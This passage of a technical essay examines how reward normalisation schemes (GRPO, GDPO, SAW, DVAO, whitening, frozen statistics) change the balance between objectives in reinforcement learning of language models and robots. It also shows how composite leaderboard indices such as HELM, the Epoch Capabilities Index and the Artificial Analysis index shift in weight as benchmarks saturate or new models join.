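| Sum of standardised rewards | 0.32 | 0.84 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Answer 1 is clearly the best under the plain sum. After standardising, answer 2 overtakes it because of a random difference of 0.1 in a reward that all four answers have almost fully earned. A point of this saturated reward now counts about six times as much as a point of the other.

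This happens mainly with rewards that vary continuously. Olaleye and colleagues point out that in a group of four answers, a pass/fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58 whenever the scores differ, so it has no tiny differences to enlarge. Their length reward, however, lay between 0.61 and about 0.76 for every answer that met its condition. When all four answers in a group met it, GDPO gave these small differences a large weight.

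GRPO can magnify a minor term too. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to carry out household tasks described in text. Success earned 10 points, and a small extra reward for predicting the next observation could add at most 0.1 over a whole attempt. When every attempt in a group failed, only the small terms varied, and GRPO divided by their small standard deviation. This cancelled out the prediction reward's weight, so weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of about the same size. In all three runs, the agents learned to predict well but completed at most 1 percent of tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, agents did as well as those trained without the prediction reward.

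The same change had the opposite effect in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments. Without the division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the required format, and none of its test outputs followed it. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the format reward was probably too small for the model to learn from unless it was enlarged. Enlarging a small reward helps if that reward carries useful information, and the standard deviation alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

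### Reducing the weight of saturated rewards

SAW, the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, weights each reward in proportion to its *coefficient of variation* (its standard deviation divided by its mean). A saturated reward has a high mean and a small spread, so its weight falls. SAW can be added to GRPO or GDPO.

| Model size and method | Tool-calling accuracy | With SAW | Gain in percentage points |
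|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.53% | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 33.82% | 34.02% | 0.20 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 36.27% | 36.35% | 0.08 |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.62% | 1.04 |

These gains are small. The benchmark has about 3,300 cases, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, although testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Each figure is an average of four evaluations, which do not show how much the result would vary if training were repeated. On a summarisation task, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same language model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores.

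The coefficient of variation also depends on where a scale has its zero. If a reward can be negative, He and colleagues shift it so that its lowest possible value is about 0. This can change the order of the coefficients, although they state that it does not. Suppose correctness, on its scale from −3 to 3, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and format has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The coefficients are 1 and 0.5, so correctness would get two thirds of the weight. Adding 3 to every correctness score lowers its coefficient to 0.25, and format then gets two thirds, even though the answers and the differences between their scores are the same. He and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that shifting compresses the coefficients, but they say it did not affect the order in their experiments.

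SAW also fails to correct a change of units when combined with GRPO. Tripling every helpfulness score triples both the mean and the standard deviation, so the SAW weight stays the same and helpfulness keeps its threefold advantage. SAW does not have this problem when combined with GDPO.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dependence on zero by measuring how far a reward's average is from its maximum, as a fraction of the reward's full range. A reward with an average of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a tenth of its range left, so the simplest version of the method multiplies its weight by 0.1. Shifting or stretching the scale makes no difference if the developers also update the stated limits. The method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, mostly based on a single training run each. It cannot be applied directly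 to a reward model whose scores have no fixed limits.

Both remedies give little weight to an objective that is nearly met. This is reasonable when the remaining variation is random differences in a length score, but in a safety reward it may consist of rare, serious failures. Suppose the nominal weights are equal, 99.9 percent of answers are safe and 50 percent are correct. The method based on the remaining range then gives safety one five-hundredth of the weight of correctness, and SAW gives it about one thirty-second. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not require the model to preserve an objective it has already met.

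### Weighting by variance

Unlike GDPO, which weights rewards equally, *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to rewards that vary more. It standardises each reward within the group, then multiplies it by its nominal weight and its standard deviation. Multiplying by the standard deviation restores the reward's original difference from the mean, so the sum is the ordinary weighted sum again, and DVAO ranks the answers to a prompt exactly as GRPO does. In the running example, helpfulness would still have three times its intended exchange rate after the change of helpfulness model.

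GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is 3.16 in the example, while DVAO divides by the sum of the separate standard deviations, 3 + 1 = 4. When rewards conflict, the total varies little, so GRPO enlarges the remaining differences. DVAO does not, so prompts on which the rewards conflict have less influence on training.

DVAO seems to help. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 42.2 percent of mathematics problems and kept 99.9 percent of its answers within the length limit, compared with 39.0 and 96.4 percent for a model trained with the plain sum. In the same test, a model trained with GDPO solved only 13.4 percent of the problems, down from 25.8 percent before training. Separate standardisation cannot be the whole cause of the drop, because a version that used it without GDPO's final batch step solved 38.8 percent. Liu and colleagues had found that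 the batch step made training more stable, and the discrepancy between the two sets of results has not been explained.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a correction that, when added to GDPO, multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number. It too changes the overall size of the advantages but not the balance between rewards.

### Rewards that overlap

Two rewards that measure nearly the same thing can together outweigh a third even after standardisation, as teaching and administration did in the dean's index. Conditional rewards make this more likely, because an answer that fails the main condition loses all the secondary rewards at once.

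*Whitening* mixes the standardised rewards to produce new signals that are uncorrelated. The Chinese company Meituan used it to train its LongCat-Flash model. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, RDPO. It replaces ordinary standardisation with a version based on the answers' rank order and compressed gaps between their scores, so that a single extreme score cannot dominate a group. This would also shrink a rare, severe penalty considerably. RDPO then whitens the rewards that apply to each type of task and adds them with equal weights.

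On a smaller model, RDPO scored 83.6 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 78.6 percent for GDPO. Its creative writing score was 21.5, lower than GDPO's 24.0 and the model's 30.1 before training. On LongCat-Flash, RDPO beat GRPO on 12 of 14 benchmarks, most clearly in open-ended tasks. Bai and colleagues did not test GDPO at that scale, so the result does not show how much whitening adds to separate normalisation.

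Whitening can even reverse an objective. Olaleye and colleagues prove that with two rewards and positive weights a and b, whitening gives the reward with the smaller weight a negative effective weight if the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. They trained a model on school mathematics with these weights for accuracy and format, and gave the format reward only for correct answers. Early in training the correlation was about 0.98, at which whitening in effect multiplies standardised accuracy by 2.94 and standardised format by −2.01. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the model had learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

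## Which changes a normaliser corrects and which it hides

PopArt, standardising and whitening all calculate their corrections from the scores alone. In the running example, the standard deviation of helpfulness rises from 1 to 3 whether the company replaces its scoring model or users start making more varied requests. A method that responds only to the standard deviation treats these changes alike, so correcting one means mishandling the other.

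### Five schemes and two changes

The table below applies five schemes to both changes. For the change of helpfulness model, the test again compares answers A and B. A scores 1 old unit higher on helpfulness and 2 units lower on safety, so it should still lose. For the change in users' requests, the test compares answers C and D. C scores 3 units higher on helpfulness and 2 units lower on safety, so it should win (3 − 2 = +1). In both cases, the exchange rate should stay at 1 unit of safety per old unit of helpfulness.

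| Scheme | New units: exchange rate | New units: A against B | Wider spread: exchange rate | Wider spread: C against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 3 | Wins (3 − 2), wrong | 1 | Wins (3 − 2), right |
| Frozen statistics from launch | 3 | Wins (3 − 2), wrong | 1 | Wins (3 − 2), right |
| Running statistics for each term | 1 | Loses (1 − 2), right | 1/3 | Loses (1 − 2), wrong |
| One running normaliser on the total | 3 | Wins (0.95 − 0.63), wrong | 1 | Wins (0.95 − 0.63), right |
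| Percentiles for each term | About 1 | Loses (38 − 68), right | About 1/3 | Loses (38 − 68), wrong |

The rows for running statistics apply once the estimates have caught up, which can take PopArt thousands of updates.

Running standardisation of each term restores every old verdict after the change of units, because it divides the tripled scores by 3. It wrongly does the same after the change of spread, when the measurement was sound, so C's lead of 3 units shrinks to 1 and C loses. If scores follow bell curves, this error reverses the verdict on about 15 percent of random pairs, as many as an uncorrected change of units does, but its reversals favour the safer answer.

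Both changes can happen at once. If the new model triples the scores while requests become twice as varied, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 6. A normaliser that uses running statistics then divides by 6 when it should divide by 3, and the exchange rate falls to a half.

Percentiles replace each score with the share of recent answers that score lower. The table assumes bell curves and pairs that lie evenly on either side of the average, where a gap of one standard deviation spans 38 percentile points. Further out, the same gap spans far fewer. An answer 3 standard deviations below average in safety and one 10 below differ by less than 0.14 of a point, so percentiles also conceal how severe the worst cases are. (DreamerV3 uses percentiles only to find a divisor for the total return, so it belongs with the single normaliser on the total.)

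An experiment on cooperation shows how a single normaliser can leave an imbalance in place. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on games in which each agent gains by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. In one method, agents reward each other with tokens worth a fixed 1, which in the simplest game is just enough to make mutual cooperation worthwhile. They then multiplied the game's payoffs by a factor that rose steadily from 1 to 5, so the tokens needed to be worth up to 5. The training program normalised each agent's total return, but cooperation among the token users still deteriorated because the tokens were now worth less relative to the payoffs. Agents that used no tokens learned as before. Cooperation also suffered when payoffs shrank, even though a token worth 1 was then more than enough,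 so insufficient token value doesn't explain every failure.

A running normaliser can also make a problem harder to notice. If every answer becomes 2 units less safe, the running mean eventually falls by 2 as well, and the average standardised safety score returns to 0. The order of the answers doesn't change, and a chart of standardised scores would look normal even though every answer is less safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that normalising advantages is useful but "can hide reward-scale problems".

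### When spread carries information

The spread of a reward can show which situations matter most. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner for self-driving cars by sampling four trajectories for each traffic scene. The reward is zero at any step with a collision, and otherwise a weighted sum of scores for comfort, speed, progress and distance from danger. In nearly 80 percent of scenes, no trajectory broke a safety rule, so the four differed only in minor ways.

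Suppose, for simplicity, that each trajectory gets one reward. The trajectories in a safe scene get 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, with the smoothest scoring highest. In a dangerous scene, one trajectory collides and gets 0, and the other three get 0.9. GRPO subtracts each scene's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the smoothest trajectory in the safe scene an advantage of 1.34 and the collision one of −1.73. Dividing by a constant 0.1 instead gives 0.3 and −6.75. Both methods keep the order within each scene, but only the constant makes the collision influence training much more than a slightly smoother ride.

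Tang and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation. The collision score, where 100 is perfect, fell from 94.83 before this training to 93.87 with GRPO, but rose to 97.32 with the constant divisor. Progress along the route was lower with the constant divisor (91.94) than with GRPO (94.11). Changing the divisor also changed the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for departing from the original planner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on dangerous scenes. It is still unusually direct evidence that standardising can work against a safety objective.

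In other applications, differences in spread are mostly a nuisance. *PackFlow* (Subramanian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose crystal structures and used a learned physics model to score each proposal's energy and the forces on its atoms. Energies grow with the size of the molecule, and both signals depend on the physics model used, so *PackFlow* standardised each signal among proposals for the same crystal before mixing them. Changing the mixing weight then shifted the trade-off smoothly. With all the weight on forces, 1.53 percent of proposals had overlapping atoms, compared with 1.71 percent with all the weight on energy, but the energy setting produced proposals closer to the real structures.

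### Frozen statistics in a medical model

Frozen statistics put signals on a common scale at the start but do not correct for later changes in spread. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, used them to train a medical question-answering model at Alibaba. The rewards included pass/fail rules and unbounded scores from reward models. Before reinforcement learning, they had the starting model answer a validation set many times and recorded each reward's mean and standard deviation. During training, they standardised the rewards with these fixed values and clipped the results at a limit such as ±5.

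They freeze the statistics because a model changes quickly early in training. Running statistics would fluctuate with it, so the same answer could earn a different reward from one step to the next and training could oscillate. Freezing also avoids magnifying the noise in a saturated term. If a format reward has a frozen standard deviation of 0.4 and nearly every answer later scores between 0.98 and 1, a gap of 0.02 becomes only 0.05 after normalisation.

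The method has two drawbacks, however. First, the frozen scale depends on what the starting model was good at. If that model earned a pass/fail reward half the time, the gap between success and failure would be 2. If it earned the reward 1 percent of the time, the gap would be about 10, or about 5 with the cut-off, and would stay that large even after the model had mastered the skill. Second, the cut-off weakens rare, severe penalties. The earlier penalty for one dangerous answer in 10,000 would have a standardised value of −100, which the cut-off would reduce to −5.

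Frozen statistics cannot correct a later change of units either. If Alibaba replaced a reward model with one whose scores were three times as large, that reward would count three times as much. About one answer in ten would also reach the limit of ±5, so the best answers would all get the same score. Scoring the original answers with the new model and recalculating the statistics would fix both problems. Since the answers are the same, any change in the spread of their scores must come from the new model.

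Xu and colleagues compared ways of setting the weights after standardising, but did not test frozen statistics against running ones. One method used a controller that adjusted the weights to make every reward contribute equally. As the model learned easy formatting skills, the controller cut their weight, the model forgot them, and the controller raised the weight again. The model's use of image search collapsed between steps 200 and 400. The controller's measure of contribution was probably part of the problem, because it uses each reward's average, and standardised rewards average about zero at the start.

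The researchers replaced the controller with weights that rise when a reward is far below its target or the model seems likely to fail, and fall when rewards overlap. On 100 difficult questions, physicians found 9 severe errors with the new weights and 21 with the controller. Removing any one of the three adjustments made training worse in some respect. But all these versions used the frozen scale, so these results can't be used to judge whether freezing helped. Better evidence comes from the translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, in which frozen statistics prevented the switch from Japanese to English.

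### A common factor for every term

A program can keep the overall size of its updates steady without changing the proportions between terms. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) give each reward its own value output, and so its own advantage. They subtract the mean from each advantage, then divide all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum. In the running example, after either change, that divisor is 3.16 for both helpfulness and safety.

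They reject standardising each advantage separately because it would eliminate the relative scale of the rewards, including the effect of the designer's coefficients. In one of their tasks, a humanoid throws a ball, and the penalty for abrupt joint movements has a coefficient of −0.000000025. Multiplying this coefficient by ten would also multiply the penalty's standard deviation by ten, so separate standardising would cancel the change. The penalty would have as much influence as the throw whatever coefficient the designer chose.

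A common factor also preserves mistakes in the proportions. It is equivalent to the single normaliser on the total in the table, so it fails after a change of units. This matters little in a simulator, where the units of the rewards change only if somebody edits the code, but on a physical robot a worn sensor could change them.

Munn and colleagues' full method, which also prevents penalties from working against the main task, improved results by an average of 9.5 percent over standard training. They did not test a version that standardised the terms separately, so their case against doing so rests on the argument about scale. That argument seems sound when designers have chosen the coefficients carefully.

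### Penalties outside the normaliser

Many systems normalise the reward but not the other terms in the training objective. If the program divides rewards by s and subtracts a penalty with coefficient c, the objective is

reward / s − c × penalty

Multiplying everything by s changes no preference, and gives

reward − (c × s) × penalty

The penalty's strength relative to the raw reward is therefore c times s, and it changes whenever s does.

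With a coefficient of c = 0.1 and a normaliser scale of s = 1, a penalty for departing from a reference model subtracts 0.1 points of reward per unit of departure. If s rises to 3, it subtracts 0.3 points. This is correct if the reward's units changed, because 0.3 new points are worth 0.1 old ones. If the spread of rewards changed instead, each point is worth what it was before, so the penalty is three times as strict. Without a normaliser, only the change of units causes an error, by making the penalty too weak.

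In GRPO, s also differs from prompt to prompt. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out the standard version, which keeps the penalty outside the standardisation, with its own coefficient. Some programs instead subtract the penalty from the reward and then standardise the result. The table compares the two for a pass/fail reward and a coefficient of 0.1, assuming the penalty adds little to the standard deviation.

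| Share of answers that pass | Standard deviation | Penalty outside: cost in raw reward | Penalty inside: cost in raw reward | Penalty inside: size in the training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the penalty is outside the normaliser, its size in the objective is always 0.1, but the amount of raw reward it offsets falls to a fifth as the pass rate rises from 50 to 99 percent. If the penalty is inside, it always offsets the same amount of raw reward, but the pressure to stay near the reference model grows fivefold over the same rise in pass rate.

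*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls the inside version misweighted because the penalty's strength varies between prompts and during training. This criticism assumes that the penalty should have a constant weight in the objective. A designer who wanted a constant exchange rate between the penalty and the reward could make the same complaint about the outside version. A stronger objection to the inside version is that when all the answers to a prompt pass, only the penalty varies, and standardising magnifies it, as it did the prediction reward in Wang's household tasks. *ARES* (2025) also favours keeping the penalty outside, arguing that merging it with the reward makes the advantages noisier and that keeping it separate lets a controller hold the departure within a set budget.

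Plan-R1 replaced the standard deviation with a constant divisor of 0.1 so that the penalty would not outweigh the differences in reward between trajectories. These differences are small because the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and dividing by 0.1 makes them ten times larger. Tang and colleagues report that performance was stable for constants from 0.0001 to 0.1, which suggests a wide tolerance, but they also found that too small a penalty coefficient harmed driving. These findings are hard to reconcile, because lowering the constant weakens the penalty relative to the reward just as lowering the coefficient does.

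The same arithmetic applies to an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for varying its choices so that it keeps exploring. As *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out, the amount of exploration depends on the ratio of the bonus's coefficient to the reward scale. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions whose rewards differ by 1 point, and the coefficient is 0.5. The best policy with the bonus included picks the better action 88 percent of the time. If the rewards triple, it does so 99.8 percent of the time and hardly explores. Dividing the rewards by 3 restores the 88 percent. But if s has tripled only because other situations have become more varied, these two rewards still differ by 1 point, and dividing them by 3 lowers the figure to 66 percent.

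DreamerV3 scales its returns so that a change of units does not alter the relative weight of its exploration bonus. Hafner and colleagues also want the agent to explore more when rewards are rare, so the scaling has to keep some of the information in the spread of returns. Standardising advantages loses this information because it gives returns the same emphasis over exploration whether or not any reward is within reach. DreamerV3 prevents this when returns are small by never dividing by less than 1. Once the spread exceeds 1, the divisor grows with any further increase, whether it comes from a change of units or a real change in returns.

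Another solution is to adjust the coefficient automatically until the policy reaches a chosen level of randomness. *DIME* (2025) does this because the right coefficient depends on the range of the rewards and would otherwise need tuning for each environment. The method still works when the reward units change, but Hafner and colleagues object that it aims for the same average randomness regardless of what returns are achievable. They found that it explored slowly when rewards were sparse and reached lower scores when rewards were dense.

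Developers should therefore recheck the coefficients outside a normaliser whenever they change what is inside it. Munn and colleagues found that their method made the robots' actions less random than standard training did, so they retuned the entropy coefficient for each method and task, searching from 0.0001 to 0.03. If a team removes a divisor of 3 from its rewards, it should multiply the coefficient of every penalty or bonus outside the normaliser by 3 to keep the old balance.

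### Choosing a scheme

The choice of normaliser depends on whether a signal's units have a fixed meaning, whether its spread carries information, and who can change its scale. A team should answer these questions separately for each signal, because signals in the same formula may need different normalisers.

If a signal's unit has a fixed meaning, such as a second or a collision, the team can choose a constant weight for it directly. Dividing by running statistics would only make that weight depend on recent data. If the units are arbitrary, as they are for most reward models, the team needs a divisor to set the initial balance between objectives and has to decide whether to keep updating it.

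Whether to freeze the divisor depends on what the spread reflects. If a wider spread means that cases differ more, the divisor should stay frozen. If the spread reflects something irrelevant, such as the size of a molecule, standardising within groups of comparable cases is reasonable. Some teams also want each objective to keep a fixed share of influence whatever the data look like. Normalising each term by its running statistics roughly achieves this when the signals are uncorrelated, but the rate at which one objective trades off against another then changes with the data.

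A frozen divisor is safe only if the team learns when the scorer changes. A team that trains its own reward model knows when the model is replaced and can recalculate the divisor on the same stored answers. An outside supplier may change its scorer with little notice, which makes it tempting to use running statistics instead.

| Signal | Do its units have a fixed meaning? | Does its spread carry information? | Who can change its scale? | Suitable scheme |
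|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in a driving simulator | Yes | Yes | The developers | Constant multiplier |
| Helpfulness score from the team's own reward model | No | Yes | The developers, by retraining | Frozen statistics, recalculated for each new model |
| Crystal energy | Only for the same crystal | Not between crystals | The developers, by changing the physics model | Standardising within each crystal |
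| Violence score from an outside moderation service | Roughly, if it is a calibrated probability | Yes | The supplier | Frozen scale, with regular rescoring of stored cases |

Normalising the violence score with running statistics would correct for a supplier's recalibration even if nobody noticed it. It would also reduce the weight of each point on the score if users began sending a mixture of harmless and extremely violent material, which is when the score matters most. Rescoring stored cases takes more work, but it lets the team tell the two changes apart.

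## Composite evaluation scores that change their balance

People also use weighted sums to compare finished AI models. A leaderboard usually averages each model's scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, so each benchmark is a term in the sum and each model is a case. New models keep joining and are usually better than the old ones. This changes the spread of scores on each benchmark, which changes the balance between benchmarks.

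### When a benchmark reaches its ceiling

Suppose a leaderboard takes an equally weighted average of scores on three benchmarks, for knowledge, mathematics and coding. At launch, the scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points across the entrants. If the scores are also uncorrelated, each benchmark has an effective weight of a third.

Two years later, nearly every new model scores between 94 and 98 percent on knowledge. The standard deviation of the knowledge scores has fallen to 1, while the other two are still at 10. The variances are now 1, 100 and 100, so knowledge has an effective weight of 0.5 percent. Dropping it at launch would have reversed the order of about 20 percent of random pairs of models, but dropping it now would reverse only 2 percent.

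The change is in the spread of the scores, so a one-point gain in knowledge still offsets a one-point loss in coding, as the designers chose. But a reader who sees "one third knowledge" in the description will misunderstand what decides the ranking.

Whether to restore the knowledge score's influence on the composite depends on whether the remaining score differences reflect real differences in knowledge. A model that scores 98 makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96, which could matter a great deal in a hospital. But if 2 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, much of that difference may be noise, and stretching the scale would magnify the noise, as it did with saturated training rewards.

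### How a new entrant can reverse a ranking

The common ways of combining scores respond differently when the set of models being compared changes. Suppose four models have taken the three tests, and model E, a specialist in mathematics and coding, is added later.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 65 | 70 |
| C | 86 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 84 | 40 | 40 |
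| E (joins later) | 30 | 62 | 65 |

The next table gives A's lead over B under five methods. A minus sign means that B is ahead.

| Method | Before E joins | After E joins |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | −1.7 points | −1.7 points |
| Rescaling from chance to maximum | −0.6 points | −0.6 points |
| Rescaling from worst to best entrant | +15.6 points | −12.2 points |
| Standardising across entrants | +0.45 | −0.34 |
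| Win rate | +11 points | −8 points |

Adding new models to the comparison does not affect the first two methods, because both use constants. Rescaling from chance to maximum corrects for guessing. If the knowledge test offers four choices per question, guessing earns 25 percent, so the method subtracts 25 from each score and divides by 75. A point on the knowledge test then counts a third more than a point on the coding test, where guessing earns nothing. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models with downloadable weights, switched from raw averages to this method in 2024. A saturated benchmark still loses its influence under either method.

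Rescaling scores by the range from worst to best restores that influence, but makes the ranking depend on which other models are included. Before E is added, knowledge scores run from 80 to 90 and coding scores from 40 to 70, so one point of knowledge offsets three points of coding. E's knowledge score of 30 stretches the knowledge range to 60 points, so one point of knowledge offsets only half a point of coding. B overtakes A although neither model's scores have changed. Standardising has the same weakness, since E raises the standard deviation of knowledge scores from 3.6 to 22.

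A model's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons, across all benchmarks and rivals, that it wins. Before E is added, A has 7 wins out of 9 and B has 6. B beats E on all three benchmarks but A beats E only on knowledge, so B finishes with 9 wins out of 12 and A with 8. This method ignores the size of each gap, so a saturated benchmark counts as much as any other, even if half a point of noise decides the order.

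### Tests on real leaderboards

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theory of voting to this problem. They treat a benchmark made up of several tasks as an election, in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. In their example, two models are tied with 10 wins each over nine tasks. When a fourth model joins, the first has 16 wins and the second 19, although the order of the original three is the same on every task. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for the first model, but the rankings they list give 16.)

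They found the same effect in HELM, a set of language-model tests from Stanford University that ranked models by win rate. Adding the weaker 80 percent of models changed the order of the top 20 percent. HELM's developers switched from win rates to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

Zhang and Hardt mixed random labels into some of the tasks in benchmarks that average scores. If half the labels in a four-choice test are random, scores of 90 and 80 percent become about 57.5 and 52.5. The random labels rescale the scores, keeping their order but halving the gap between them, so the task counts for half as much in the average. Rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard shifted considerably when random labels were added this way.

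Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the ones whose tasks disagreed most were also the most sensitive to such changes. This fits the earlier finding that weights hardly matter when all the signals rank cases alike. But Zhang and Hardt looked for the largest change in rank they could produce, so their results don't show how far rankings usually drift.

*Beyond Arrow*, a later paper by Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), looks for conditions under which the problem disappears. They ranked models by accuracy, speed and brevity on HELM's version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2 to a field of 15 moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two it pushed only Claude-3-Opus down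 a rank on speed. They found flips of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The alternative they study is a majority vote between each pair of models. In the example above, B beats A by two benchmarks to one, whichever other models are included. The drawback is that majorities can form a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. At least one set of three measures produced such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

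Circles cannot occur if the rankings are *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in one line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are in either direction from a single best spot. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, or 41 percent, which is often enough to make it worth checking. But a majority vote still treats a tiny lead like a huge one, as Condorcet's rule does.

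### Placing benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI avoids fixed weights altogether. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

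A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A statistical program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the published scores.

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
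|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 180 | 94% | 99.9% |

Raising a model's capability score from 140 to 150 adds 47 percentage points to its ARC-AGI result, but raising it from 170 to 180 adds only half a percentage point. Once models have passed a benchmark, the program separates them mainly by their results on harder ones, so influence shifts to the harder benchmarks even though nobody has edited a weight.

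The formula also gives more weight to gains near the ceiling than a raw average does. On WeirdML, a rise from 50 to 52 percent corresponds to one point of capability, and a rise from 96 to 98 percent corresponds to about nine. This seems right if the answer key is sound, but errors in the key could look like large differences in ability.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a "rough plan" to keep those values as Epoch AI adds benchmarks. The anchors stop the whole scale from sliding, but other models' scores can still change. Suppose GPT-5 is initially two internal units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer model is one unit above GPT-5. Each unit is worth 10 points, so the newer model gets 160. If a new benchmark widens the gap between the anchors to 2.5 units and the newer model stays one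 unit above GPT-5, each unit is worth 8 points and the newer model drops to 158.

A more basic objection is that one scale cannot measure every ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. Its version of the index models each test-taker as having four abilities. The meaning of a single scale can also drift. If most of the benchmarks that still separate the best models test coding, "capability" at the top of the scale will increasingly mean coding ability. Epoch AI now also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, which makes such a shift easier to see.

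### Nine versions of one index

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the more traditional method, a weighted average, and rebuilds it often. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the Intelligence Index in 2026. The current version, 5.0.1, combines nine evaluations and splits the weight equally among knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

Saturation was one reason for these changes. In January, version 4.0 dropped three tests that the top models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company published it, has invested in Artificial Analysis.) The leading model then scored 51, which left plenty of room for higher scores.

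Replacing tests keeps the index useful for choosing between current models, but scores from different versions aren't comparable. On 31 May, Claude Opus 4.8 had 61 points and Kimi K2.6 had 54, according to a copy of the ranking in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). In June, version 4.1 replaced several tests and raised the weight of agent tasks from 25 to 34 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) then listed the same two models at 56 and 43. The gap grew from 7 points to 13, although neither model had changed. Raschka (2026) warns of this problem in *AA Intelligence Index* and therefore records the date of each set of scores.

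The listed weights also don't show how Artificial Analysis converts each result to a common scale. Most of the evaluations produce percentages, but AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with 15 percent of the weight, mainly produces an Elo rating, which reflects how often a model's work beats that of its rivals. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about 91 percent of comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so that lead adds 3 points to the index, the same as a lead of 20 percentage points on FrontierCode, a coding test with the same weight. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the Elo lead would add 6 points, and the published weight would still be 15 percent.

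A model's Elo rating depends on the other models rated with it, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds that model. Models added later therefore don't change published scores, but a change in the rating method still can. The change in September shifted the ratings but largely preserved their order. If a new method widened every gap between ratings by a fifth, AA-Briefcase would count for a fifth more in comparisons between models.

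### When the scorer changes

Many evaluations rely on a model or an outside service to score answers, such as Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) used the API in April 2023 to rescore the texts behind HELM's published toxicity results, and the ranking of the models changed. Since the texts were the same, the new scores reflect a change in how the service scores text, not in how the models behave.

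They also found that HELM's toxicity figures weren't comparable with those from studies that followed the original test procedure. HELM's settings often made a model write the same continuation five times. If it was toxic, HELM counted it once but still divided by five, which gives 20 percent instead of 100. A researcher who combined HELM's figures with those from other studies could easily have mistaken the discrepancy for a difference between models.

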